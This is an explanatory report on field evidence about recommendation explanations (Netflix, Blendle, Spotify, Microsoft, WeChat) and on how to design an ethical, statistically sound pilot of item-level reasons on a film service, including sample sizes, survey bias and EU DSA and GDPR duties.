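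| Answer | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Yes | 65 |
| Somewhat | 24 |
| No | 26 |
| I don't know | 5 |

In total, 89 people (74%) wanted reasons at least somewhat. But users who care about explanations may have been more likely to reply, and the question did not mention any drawbacks, such as extra text on the screen.

Survey participants also saw mock-ups with different kinds of reason and rated, on a five-point scale, whether the reason "makes me trust the algorithm that selected this article for me". Average ratings ranged from 3.0 for a single reason, such as "Because you like politics", to 3.5 for a bar chart. The differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reasons were not based on the participants' own reading, and nobody rated their trust in the algorithm without a reason, so these ratings cannot show whether reasons increase trust.

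Blendle then ran a 24-day test in which it randomly assigned all its users to a group with reasons for recommendations or a group without. To keep the design change small, it put the reasons behind an "i" icon that users had to hover over to read them.

The outcome was the number of articles opened per user per day, excluding articles for which the user asked for a refund. This is better than counting every open, because an explanation can persuade people to open articles that disappoint them, and this measure leaves out the ones they return. The group shown reasons opened 0.33% more articles than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.77).

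Only 9.8% of the group with reasons ever looked at one. Among users who opened an article, about 1% had seen its reason in the previous two minutes. Users looked most often at the reason stating that the editors considered the article one of the best stories of the day, which did not explain a personalised choice because it applied whatever the reader's preferences. This reason may have attracted attention because these articles were at the top of the page.

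About three quarters of the survey's respondents wanted reasons, but only about a tenth of the users who could see reasons looked at one. Part of this gap may come from the design, since the survey's mock-ups displayed reasons openly and the live service hid them. ter Hoeve and colleagues suggest that a more prominent design might give a different result, and *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) repeats this suggestion in its review of live news tests. But displaying reasons does not guarantee that people will read them. In the student drop-out study, Spillner and colleagues were surprised by how little time participants spent on explanations already on the screen.

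The Blendle test cannot rule out that reasons have an effect. The paper's test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −2% to +3% for the difference in articles opened. Few people read a reason, so any effect on them would be heavily diluted in the group average. Netflix's gains of 0.2% and 0.3% fall well within this interval, so the two tests do not conflict. Netflix could detect such small differences because its test included tens of millions of members.

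### Which reasons attract more clicks

Some live tests compare explanations with one another. Gai and Klesse (2019), in *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, worked with a media company that sends social science articles to subscribers on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Near the end of each day's main article, readers saw links to two older articles. One link was labelled "People who like this article also like", and the other had a label about the articles' similarity.

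The researchers had no data on individual readers, so they randomly assigned articles to the labels. They calculated the click rate by dividing new reads of the linked article by reads of the main article.

| | First test | Second test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 31 days | 33 days |
| Linked articles | 62 | 66 |
| Similarity label | "More analyses of scientific research" | "Similar to this article" |
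| Click rate, "People who like this" | 0.72% | 1.25% |
| Click rate, similarity label | 0.51% | 1.06% |
| *p*-value | Below 0.001 | 0.015 |

In the first test, the label about other readers increased clicks by about 40%. The main articles averaged just under 3,000 reads, so the increase was about six clicks per linked article.

The second result depends on how the researchers analysed the data. They excluded one article with the similarity label because its click rate was 24%. If they had included it, the similarity label would have done better, though not significantly. They also adjusted for whether articles were from the current year, because the two groups differed on this. Without the adjustment, the rates were 1.01% and 0.88%, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.075).

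Both *p*-values are probably too low. Gai and Klesse recorded each article's click rate four times over two weeks, and their model accounts for links that appeared on the same day but not for repeated measurements of the same article. Most of the new reads in the first test came within 24 hours, so the later measurements added little information. If the four measurements together hold only about as much information as one, the standard errors should be about twice as large, and neither difference would be significant at the 5% level.

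Readers also saw both links together, so a click on one may have replaced a click on the other. The tests therefore show at most which label was more attractive, not whether either label increased total clicks. The first test included nine articles that were not recommended, and these gained fewer reads than the recommended ones. But they had no link at the end of the main article, so this comparison measures the effect of adding a link.

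The label about other readers was also not based on what readers had liked, because the researchers matched the linked articles to the main ones at random. In a follow-up survey of 780 subscribers, people who read this label agreed more strongly that the recommendation was based on readers' shared tastes (4.38 out of 6, compared with 4.18 for the similarity label). If the label increased clicks, it may have done so by misleading readers. That would be evidence of persuasion, and readers who found out would have reason to trust the company less.

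The same wording may not work for everyone. Gai and Klesse also ran an online experiment in which 403 people looked at paintings and could click to see a recommended one. "People who like this painting also like" attracted more clicks than "Similar painting to this" among people who rarely or never visited art museums, but the difference was not significant among frequent visitors. Film enthusiasts may similarly doubt that other people's tastes match their own.

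A company can also let an algorithm learn which explanation to show each user. Spotify's home page arranges music in rows, each with a heading that explains its recommendations. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learns which music and which explanations each user responds to. The system is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that usually shows the option it predicts will do best but sometimes tries others to learn more about them.

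In a simple version, the algorithm picks an explanation at random a fixed share of the time. With ten explanations and a share of 10%, it shows the one it expects to do best in 91% of cases and each of the others in 1%. These random trials matter because early results are unreliable. Two songs that each have a true click rate of 10% will get the same number of clicks from ten showings each only 31% of the time. Without further trials, the algorithm might drop one of them because of bad luck.

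The summary in ACM RecSys' *Paper Session 1* reports that the system significantly improved user engagement in tests with live traffic. Engagement meant playing at least one song from the recommended playlist, according to Xu and colleagues. But the system chose both the music and the explanations, so better music could account for some or all of the improvement. To isolate the effect of the explanations, Spotify would need to vary the headings while keeping the music the same.

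The random choices inside such a system do not replace an A/B test, a point that Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* makes about contextual bandits in general. A company still has to compare the whole system with a fixed version or an earlier one to find out whether it is any better.

McInerney and colleagues also ask whether the outcome their system maximises approximates user satisfaction well. This is a serious concern for explanations because a system that learns only from plays will favour headings that make people press play, even if they then dislike the music. The system could become more persuasive without anyone intending it.

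### How quickly people open a document

The Microsoft study by Xu and colleagues is unusual because it measured time on a live platform. The office.com home page shows users a row of recommended documents, each with a reason, such as "a colleague edited this" or "a colleague commented on this". The study has an observational part, which only describes what users did, and an experimental part, which randomly varied the reasons.

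The observational part used May 2019 logs from about 800,000 users. When users opened a document from the recommendations, they took 53% as long as when it was recommended but they opened it elsewhere, and 38% as long as when it was not recommended.

These figures do not show that recommendations made people work faster. Documents that the software recommends may be easier to find anyway, for example because they are recent. The analysis also covered only users who had clicked on a recommendation that month, and only visits in which they opened a document within three minutes, so it left out failed searches. Every recommendation came with a reason, so the comparison does not measure how much time the reasons saved.

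When someone opens a document, researchers have a good idea of what she was looking for, which is harder to tell from film logs. Xu and colleagues could therefore calculate how often people used a correct recommendation. When the recommendations included the document someone eventually opened, she opened it from there 73% of the time. In the other cases, she may have overlooked the recommendation or followed a habit, such as opening the file from an email. This measure is more informative than a click rate because it counts only correct recommendations.

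The experiment ran for two weeks in August and September 2019 on 10% of users. Each time a document appeared, the software randomly picked one of its four highest-ranked reasons, all of which were true of the document. Xu and colleagues did not include a control arm without reasons because they were concerned that removing them would make the service worse for users.

Random selection alone does not make every comparison fair, because the software can give a colleague's comment as the reason only for documents that have one. Those documents may be more urgent than others, whatever reason is displayed. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of reasons using only documents for which both were available. This reversed the results for two of the reasons.

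| | All documents | Documents with both reasons available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People more often used a correct recommendation with | "Shared by a colleague" | "Commented on by a colleague" |
| People opened the document faster with | "Commented on by a colleague" | "Shared by a colleague" |

The right-hand column is better evidence of the effect of the reasons themselves. However, the difference in time was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.1), and the researchers compared ten pairs of reasons on three outcomes, so chance probably produced some of the differences. A clearer finding is that reasons that only mentioned that people had opened the document before led to fewer clicks and less use of correct recommendations than any other kind. Xu and colleagues suggest that these reasons contain the least information.

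The experiment shows that which reason is given can affect how people find documents on a live platform. It doesn't show whether people find documents faster with a reason than without one. The results may not apply to film recommendations, because office workers usually know which document they want and only have to recognise it, while film subscribers have to decide whether they would like something unfamiliar.

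### Which results concern trust, speed or persuasion

Researchers can also survey the users of a live platform. Zanker and Ninaus (2010) ran an online experiment on a real platform to test explanations that used product knowledge to argue why an item matched the user's preferences. People found the recommender more usable with these explanations. Another experiment on a real platform, published in 2012, found that explanations significantly increased how useful people considered the recommender and how willing they were to use it again and recommend it to others.

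People who trust a recommender are more likely to want to use it again, but so are people who just find it convenient. These experiments therefore support the claim about usability more directly than the claim about trust. They also relied on self-reports, so they do not show whether users actually returned or chose faster.

| Study | What researchers compared | Outcome | Result | What it bears on |
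| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kong and colleagues (Netflix) | Checked explanations and none | Viewing of new titles; sessions with a play | +0.2%; +0.3% | Persuasion or easier choice |
| ter Hoeve and colleagues (Blendle) | Reasons behind an icon and none | Articles opened per user | +0.33%, not significant | Persuasion |
| Gai and Klesse (WeChat) | Two labels | Click rate | +0.21 and +0.19 percentage points | Persuasion |
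| McInerney and colleagues (Spotify) | A system that learns, on live traffic | Engagement | Significantly higher | Persuasion, mixed with better music |
| Xu and colleagues (Microsoft) | Different true reasons | Clicks, use of correct recommendations, time to open | Varied with the reason | Speed, but only between reasons |
| Zanker and Ninaus | Explanations on a real platform | Perceived usability | Higher | Usability |

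Explanations could have produced Netflix's result either by persuading members or by helping them recognise titles they would enjoy. Telling these apart would require data on how much members liked what they watched. Blendle's refund rule gives some indication of satisfaction, but a disappointed reader may not bother to ask for her money back.

None of the log-based results is direct evidence of trust. Blendle asked about trust only in its survey of mock-ups. If it had asked both groups the same question at the end of the 24 days, it could have compared their trust in the algorithm, provided the question did not mention a reason.

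Live tests from 2025 and 2026 that survey users about trust or time their decisions are hard to find, and recent evidence on both comes mainly from controlled studies. In the simulated smartwatch study by Wang and colleagues, explanations that were always visible increased trust but made people take longer to respond. Participants had to respond to every recommendation, whereas a Netflix member can ignore the text and keep scrolling, so the delay might be smaller on a live service. Netflix could probably check this from its own logs, which likely record when each member opened the app and when a title started to play.

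## How to design a public pilot on a live platform

Suppose a film service is deciding whether to put a one-sentence reason for the recommendation under every title on its home screen, which currently shows only posters and titles. It announces a four-week pilot. The pilot is worth running only if its results could change the decision, so before it starts, the team settles which results would lead it to launch the reasons, rewrite them or drop the idea.

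| Part of the protocol | The film service's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Users | Adult accounts that open the home screen after the start date |
| Arms | No text, a real reason, and a placebo only if it is ethical |
| Trust | Average score on a validated questionnaire in week four |
| Time | From opening the home screen to starting a new film, in weeks three and four |
| Decision quality | Share of started films that subscribers give up on within 20 minutes |
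| Length | Four weeks, with logs for eight weeks afterwards |

### One outcome for each claim

If explanations had no effect, a team that tested ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The film service therefore picks one primary outcome for trust and one for time. Because it could announce a significant result on either one, it tests each at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% or less.

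The trust questions are about the service, so people in every arm can answer them. The team records a visit that ends without a film choice as ten minutes, the longest decision time the plan allows, so that the analysis still includes people who leave without choosing. The team then averages the logarithms of each subscriber's decision times to get one number per person.

Decision quality doesn't have to improve, but it must not fall by more than a margin set in the plan. A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show this, because a small pilot could miss serious harm. If subscribers without explanations give up on 30% of the films they start, the team will accept at most 32% with explanations, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase has to lie below 2 percentage points. An estimated increase of 0.5 points would pass with an interval from −0.5 to 1.5 but fail with one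 from −2 to 3.

Giving up on a film is an imperfect sign of a bad choice, since people also stop because they fall asleep, and some finish films they dislike. It also gives no information about films that subscribers rejected. The service therefore pays a few hundred volunteers from each arm to predict whether they would like each of ten recommended films, and then to watch a random selection that includes some they turned down. Their answers measure discrimination, which is how well the volunteers can tell films they will like from films they won't.

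### Arms and assignment

The main comparison is between showing the real reason and showing no text, because the service has to choose between those two screens. Adding a placebo arm raises an ethical problem. Even when its text is true, as in "Our system selected this film for you", a placebo is meant to look like a reason when it isn't one, and subscribers are paying for the service. The film service could test the placebo only on its paid volunteers, after telling them that some texts may be uninformative. This test would be less realistic, but the launch decision doesn't depend on its result.

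A computer assigns each account to an arm at random and keeps it there on every device. Assigning each visit separately would let the effects of explanations carry over into visits without them. Assigning each profile separately would put people who share a television in different arms.

The team then checks that the assignment worked. If each of 50,000 accounts has an equal chance of being in either arm, one arm will rarely end up with more than about 25,200. A count of 25,500 points to a fault, such as reasons that crash the app on older televisions before it can log the visit. The team also compares the arms on something the reasons should not affect, such as how long people take to resume an episode they have already started. If the arms differ, the team should look for a fault before interpreting any other results.

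The analysis plan specifies the outcomes, the statistical model, the cutoffs for extreme decision times, the subgroups and how the team will handle missing data. The team files a dated copy with an outside registry before it assigns the first account to a test group.

### How many subscribers the pilot needs

If trust scores have a standard deviation of *s* and each arm has *n* people, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2*s*²/*n*). For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least *z*₁ = 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all pilots would miss it, because half of their estimates would come out lower. To detect it 80% of the time, the true difference *d* has to be another *z*₂ = 0.84 standard errors larger:

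*d* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) √(2*s*²/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives:

*n* per arm = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² *s*² / *d*²

To detect a difference in trust of 0.2 standard deviations, the pilot needs about 393 people per arm. To detect a 10% cut in decision time, which is a difference of 0.105 on the natural log scale, it needs about 905 per arm if log times have a standard deviation of 0.8.

These figures apply only if everyone in the explanation arm sees an explanation. At Blendle, which hid its reasons behind an icon, only 9.8% of users saw one. If an explanation raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations among those who see it and does nothing for the rest, average trust across the arm rises by 0.2 × 0.098 = 0.0196 standard deviations. The pilot then needs about 40,900 people per arm. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the share who see an explanation, so if about a tenth see one, the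 pilot needs roughly a hundred times as many people as it would if everyone did.

| Outcome | Smallest difference among people who see a reason | Everyone sees one | 60% see one | 9.8% see one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (completed questionnaires) | 0.2 standard deviations | 393 | 1,090 | 40,900 |
| Time | 10% | 905 | 2,510 | 94,200 |
| Films given up on | 2 percentage points | 8,240 | 22,900 | 858,000 |

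The last row assumes that each subscriber contributes one film and that the true share of abandoned films is 30% in both arms. This outcome requires the most people because the margin is small compared with how much the outcome varies. A team that set its sample size using only trust and decision time would have far too few people to rule out worse choices.

Testing trust and decision time each at the 2.5% significance level instead of 5% increases the number of accounts needed for each by about 21%. Data from before the pilot can reduce the number needed for decision time. If subscribers' log decision times last month and this month have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for last month's times cuts that number by 36%. The film service expects 60% of subscribers to see at least one explanation and chooses 25,000 accounts per arm.

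Low exposure can also make a harmful explanation look safe. If 9.8% of subscribers see the reasons and this makes them abandon 10 percentage points more of their films, the average for the whole arm rises by less than 1 point, which is within the margin. The plan therefore states the minimum exposure at which a pass on decision quality counts. Making the reasons easy to see is the easiest improvement for the service to make, because raising exposure from 9.8% to 60% reduces the required sample size by a factor of about 37.

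### Who saw an explanation

The main analysis compares everyone assigned to explanations with everyone assigned to the control arm, whether or not they saw an explanation. This intention-to-treat comparison keeps the randomized groups intact and estimates what would happen if the service launched the same design.

Comparing the control arm with only those subscribers who opened an explanation gives a biased result, because those subscribers chose to open it. Suppose that explanations behind an icon have no effect. In each arm, 10% of subscribers are film enthusiasts with an average trust score of 5.5, and the others average 4.0, so both arms average 4.15. If only the enthusiasts open the explanations, those who opened one score 1.35 points above the control arm on average. For decision time, the bias could make explanations look worse than they are, because people who can't decide may be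 more likely to open one.

The team can remove unexposed people more fairly by logging exposure in both arms. In the control arm, the software works out which explanation it would have shown and records when the slot for it comes on screen, but doesn't display it. Running the same calculations in both arms also keeps loading times equal. Until a subscriber first reaches a slot, her screen is the same as it would have been in the other arm, so the explanation cannot have affected who gets there. The team can then compare the subscribers in each arm who reached a slot. It can't do the same for people who opened an explanation, because subscribers in the control arm have nothing to open.

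The team can also estimate the effect of seeing an explanation by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in exposure between the arms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) used this method on a large Chinese short-video platform. For a week in 2022, the platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities told late-night viewers to go to sleep. Of the users assigned to the boost, 18.48% received a reminder, as did 2.26% of the control group, because the ordinary ranking sometimes picked these videos. Total app use was 2.18% higher among everyone assigned to the boost than in the control group. This implies a rise of about 13.5% for users who received a reminder only because of their assignment.

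The division is valid only if assignment has no effect on people who aren't exposed. On the film service, an extra line of text might push some titles off the first screen, which would affect subscribers who never read it. The logs also give only an upper limit on how many people read the reasons.

### Inviting people to the trust survey

The service invites a random sample of subscribers from both arms to answer questions. It sends all the invitations on the same day, with the same wording and no mention of explanations. It invites subscribers whether or not they have played a film, because explanations may affect who plays one. Most accounts get no invitation, so that the questions can't influence their choices.

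At the 22% response rate of Blendle's survey, the film service has to invite about 6,000 subscribers per arm to get the 1,320 answers it needs at 60% exposure and the 2.5% level. The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. Ter Hoeve and colleagues report that about two thirds of the invited Blendle users were subscribers, as were 103 of the 120 who answered. This means that about 29% of the invited subscribers answered, compared with 9% of those who paid by the article.

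If the same kinds of people ignore the survey in both arms, the comparison is still fair, although it describes only people who answer. The comparison is biased when explanations affect who answers. Suppose explanations don't change anyone's trust, and half of each arm is satisfied, with a trust score of 5, while the other half is dissatisfied, with a score of 3. In the control arm, 20% of both groups respond, so the average is 4.0. In the explanation arm, 20% of the satisfied subscribers respond but only 10% of the dissatisfied ones do, because they are tired of reading the explanations, so the average is 4.33.

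The team can give more weight to answers from groups that responded less often, such as new subscribers or light viewers. This corrects only for differences the team has recorded. It can also choose a few hundred people at random from those who didn't answer, pay them to respond, and compare their scores with those of the original respondents.

A third method calculates how much a gap in response rates could bias the estimated effect. If 22% respond in the explanation arm and 20% in the control arm, about one in eleven of the answers in the explanation arm may come from people who would not have answered without explanations. The team recalculates the effect once without the highest-scoring eleventh of that arm's answers and once without the lowest-scoring eleventh. If the scores follow a bell curve, the estimate moves by about 0.18 standard deviations in each direction. A gap of 2 percentage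 points in response rates can therefore create uncertainty almost as large as the effect the pilot was designed to detect.

### Novelty, practice and early results

The effect of explanations can change as subscribers get used to them. If explanations change decision time by +5%, +1%, −3% and −5% in four successive weeks, the monthly average is close to zero, but subscribers are choosing faster by the end. An early gain in trust may also fade over the month.

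The film service therefore bases its main decision-time result on weeks three and four, but also reports each week separately. It reports how many subscribers in each arm were still visiting, because those who stopped have no times to record. It should report new subscribers separately, since they never used the old screen. After a launch, the service can keep 5% of accounts without explanations for another six months to see whether the effect lasts.

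Managers will want to see the results before the pilot ends. If explanations have no effect and the team tests for a benefit at the 5% level after each of the four weeks, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 13%. Requiring a *p*-value below 0.018 at every test would reduce this to about 5%. The film service uses the simpler option of testing for benefits only once, at the end. Stopping early for a benefit would also leave it with results only from the weeks when novelty is strongest.

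Harm is different, and an independent member of staff checks for it every week. The pilot stops if:

- the whole confidence interval for the rise in abandoned films lies above 2 percentage points
- cancellations are higher in the explanation arm, with a *p*-value below 0.01
- reviewers find that more than 2% of a weekly sample of reasons are false
- a reason reveals something sensitive about a subscriber.

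The last rule requires no statistics. One case is enough for the team to turn the explanations off while it finds the cause.

### When the recommender learns from the pilot

The reminders on the short-video platform were meant to reduce late-night use, but use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% during the campaign week. It was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the boost had ended, although the campaign had changed at most one in 400 of the videos each user received per day.

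Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from how people reacted. It had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When the boost showed them more, they watched it, and the system changed what it recommended next. During the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos in their feeds was 3.9% higher in relative terms than in the control group, the share of anime was 2.5% higher, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower.

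Luo and colleagues tested the learning explanation against the possibility that the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content. They analyzed what the platform recommended separately from how often people watched the recommendations. Categories that tended to appear in celebrity fans' feeds gained a larger share of recommendations. People also became more likely to watch what was recommended, but this increase was not clearly larger in categories related to celebrities. This supports the learning explanation but doesn't prove it. For example, if late-night feeds contain more games than daytime ones, some of the change in the feeds could come from people staying up later.

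Chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise in late-night use. The analysis of the campaign week treats each person's eight days of use as eight independent observations, which understates the standard errors, but the conclusion would hold even if the true standard errors were almost three times as large.

Explanations can change the ranking indirectly, because they can influence what people play and the recommender learns from that. If reasons often name a famous actor, subscribers may try more films with stars, and the system will then recommend more of them. By week four, subscribers in the two arms are then seeing different films as well as different text. The difference in films is part of the effect when deciding whether to launch, since it would also happen after a launch. But it confounds the claim that explanations build trust, because better or worse films could have changed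 the trust scores.

The arms can also influence each other. Most recommenders learn from all users together, so plays in the explanation arm change the control arm's recommendations. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* and an earlier paper, *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), call the resulting error symbiosis bias. The earlier paper compares three remedies: training each arm's algorithm only on data from that arm, dividing both the users and the catalogue between the arms, and assigning each cluster as a whole to one arm.

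Complete separation has drawbacks, as *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) also points out, and is often not feasible. Each separate model has less data to learn from, so both arms may get worse recommendations than subscribers would after a launch. Dividing the catalogue would hide half the films from each participant. Freezing the model for four weeks keeps the arms comparable but prevents it from learning about new releases.

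The film service can avoid most of these problems by training the shared part of its model only on subscribers outside the pilot. Both arms then use the same model, which is still updated with new films. Each subscriber's personal profile also updates with her own plays, so the service freezes the profiles of a random half of each arm. In the frozen half, any effect on trust must come from the text and the choices it leads to, not from changes in the recommendations. Comparing the two halves gives a rough estimate of how much the profile updates add to the effect, though a precise estimate would need far more subscribers.

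The team also logs the mix of recommended genres in each arm every week to see whether the arms are diverging. If the explanations turn out to have misled people, the team removes the pilot's plays from the training data before retraining the model. Otherwise, the recommender would keep learning from choices that subscribers regretted.

Subscribers can also influence each other directly, by talking about films or through a most-watched list based on plays from both arms. Luo and colleagues expect influence through a shared recommender to make the arms more alike, so their estimates would be too low, if anything. The film service can calculate its most-watched list from accounts outside the pilot. It can't stop friends from talking, but a conversation about one film is unlikely to change many people's trust in the service.

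### Checking that the reasons are true

An explanation can be wrong about the film, the subscriber or the ranking. An automatic judge like the one Kong and colleagues describe at Netflix can check an explanation against the subscriber's viewing history and the facts about the film. Human reviewers then check a weekly sample. At Netflix, this sample included explanations that the judge had rejected, which can reveal good ones rejected by mistake.

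Checking for the third kind of error requires an experiment on the recommender. If the explanation is "Because you liked three slow crime dramas", the team deletes those films from a copy of the subscriber's history and runs the ranking again. If the recommended film stays in the same place, the crime dramas probably weren't why it appeared, and the service can replace the explanation with a plain description of the film.

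If reviewers check 300 random reasons and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, with 20 titles on the home screen, a subscriber would see a false reason about once every five visits.

The software runs the same checks in the control arm and records which titles would have had an approved reason. If a quarter of reasons fail, titles shown without a reason may lose plays to titles shown with one. The team can detect this only if it knows, for both arms, which titles' reasons passed.

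### Consent and people who need more protection

For a line of true text about a film, a clear notice and an easy opt-out seem proportionate. Asking every subscriber to opt in would also respect their choice, but those who agreed might be more curious and trusting than the rest, and they would know what the pilot was about. The service offers the opt-out before assignment so that it affects both arms equally. Volunteers who watch films they had rejected, or who see placebos, give explicit consent because the study requires more of them.

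The notice says that the service is testing designs for its home screen. It doesn't say that the company hopes the new text will increase trust, since that could influence the answers. The service publishes the full details afterwards.

A reason such as "Because you watched a documentary about leaving a violent partner" could endanger a subscriber if it appears on a shared television. The software therefore never names films about health, religion, sexuality or abuse in a reason, even if they affected the ranking. Screen readers read out every line of text, so 20 reasons may slow blind subscribers much more than others. The service tests the design with blind subscribers before the pilot and reports their times separately if there are enough of them.

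The pilot leaves out children's profiles. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, notes that a platform may already know from data it holds for other purposes that some of its users are minors. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) advise against age checks that identify users or permanently store their age. The film service can instead rely on the profile settings that parents have already chosen.

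### What the control arm must still receive

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, which it defines as services that store information and distribute it to the public at their users' request. A film service that lets people upload their own films probably meets this definition, but one that shows only titles it has licensed may not.

Article 27 of the Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between several ways of ranking, the control for switching must be easy to reach from where the recommendations appear. The article doesn't require a reason beside each item, so omitting these item-level reasons from a control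 arm doesn't violate it.

Platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large" must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's tastes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) thinks platforms should present both versions equally on first use and not nudge people towards the profiled one. A message such as "Turn on personal recommendations to see why we chose this" could be a nudge.

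The EDPB adds that a platform can't keep profiling people while they use the version without personalisation. The platform should use records of which version people choose only to comply with the Act, and should not keep a history of these choices. The film service should therefore not treat "turned off personalisation" as an outcome of the pilot, although it would be an interesting sign of distrust. The EDPB published these guidelines as a draft for consultation in September 2025, and they interpret the law but are not law.

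The official text from the Council of the EU also requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks before they deploy features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A one-sentence explanation under a film title is unlikely to meet that threshold. A platform that does carry out an assessment must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the film service counts as an online platform. The service needs a legal basis for using viewing histories, both to recommend films and to run the pilot, and must tell people how it uses their data. Stricter rules cover data that reveal religion, health or sexual orientation, as viewing histories can. The GDPR also requires meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The European Data Protection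 Board doesn't rule out that some recommendations count as such decisions, and mentions housing and job offers. Film recommendations are much less likely to qualify, but a job site running the same pilot might not be allowed to withhold that information from its control arm.

Where these rules apply, subscribers in every arm must still get:

- the description of the recommender in the terms and conditions
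- the control for switching between ranking options, including one without profiling on a very large platform
- the information about how the service uses their personal data
- the label on any paid promotion, with the main reasons why they are seeing it.

The last item matters if a studio pays for a place on the home screen. "You are seeing this advert because you watch thrillers" resembles an ordinary explanation, but the service can't remove it for an experiment.

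Some of these rules may change. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a position on reforming the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament will probably adopt its own position in February 2027, and nothing is law until the two sides agree (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). A pilot that starts before they agree has to follow the existing GDPR.

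Placebo text also comes under consumer law, which already prohibits misleading commercial practices. In November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would turn the current directive on unfair practices into a directly applicable regulation with the same substance and add nearly twenty obligations for digital services. This is also only a proposal, but the film service has no reason to expect from it looser rules on misleading text.

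### What to publish

The service commits to publishing the results before it knows them, because otherwise it would be tempted to report only a success. When the pilot ends, it publishes its dated plan, along with every change it made and why. The report gives the exact wording of the explanations and the questionnaire, the number of accounts in each arm, exposure, response rates, and the results for every outcome in the plan, with confidence intervals. Readers can then judge whether a finding of "no effect" rules out a useful benefit or only reflects a small sample.

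The service keeps individual viewing histories private, even with names removed, because a list of unusual films can identify a person. Weekly averages for each arm are enough for most readers. The service can let outside researchers repeat the analysis on its own computers.

### Which result supports which decision

The plan also contains the following table, so that nobody can change the rules once the results are in.

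| Result | Likely meaning | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust rises, and choices and discrimination both improve | The reasons help people judge films | Launch, and keep a small control group |
| Trust rises, with no change in discrimination | People feel more confident but judge films no better | Don't claim better decisions. Revise the reasons, unless other evidence shows that subscribers had trusted the service too little |
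| Trust rises, but response rates differ between the arms | The survey may have lost dissatisfied people | Follow up those who didn't answer before deciding |
| Time falls, and subscribers give up on more films | The reasons persuade people to choose too soon | Don't launch. Rewrite the reasons to include drawbacks |
| Time falls, and the quality check passes with adequate exposure | The reasons save searching | Launch, and claim only the saving in time |
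| Time rises slightly, and choices improve | Reading takes time but pays off | Launch, without claiming that people choose faster |
| No effect, with low exposure | The pilot tested a design that few people noticed | Make the reasons more visible and run a new pilot |
| No effect, with high exposure and narrow intervals | Any benefit is too small to matter | Drop this version |
| No effect, with wide intervals | The pilot was too small | Draw no conclusion. Run a larger pilot or stop |
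| Volunteers trust the service equally with real reasons and placebos | Having some text may matter more than what it says | Don't claim that the reasons themselves build trust |
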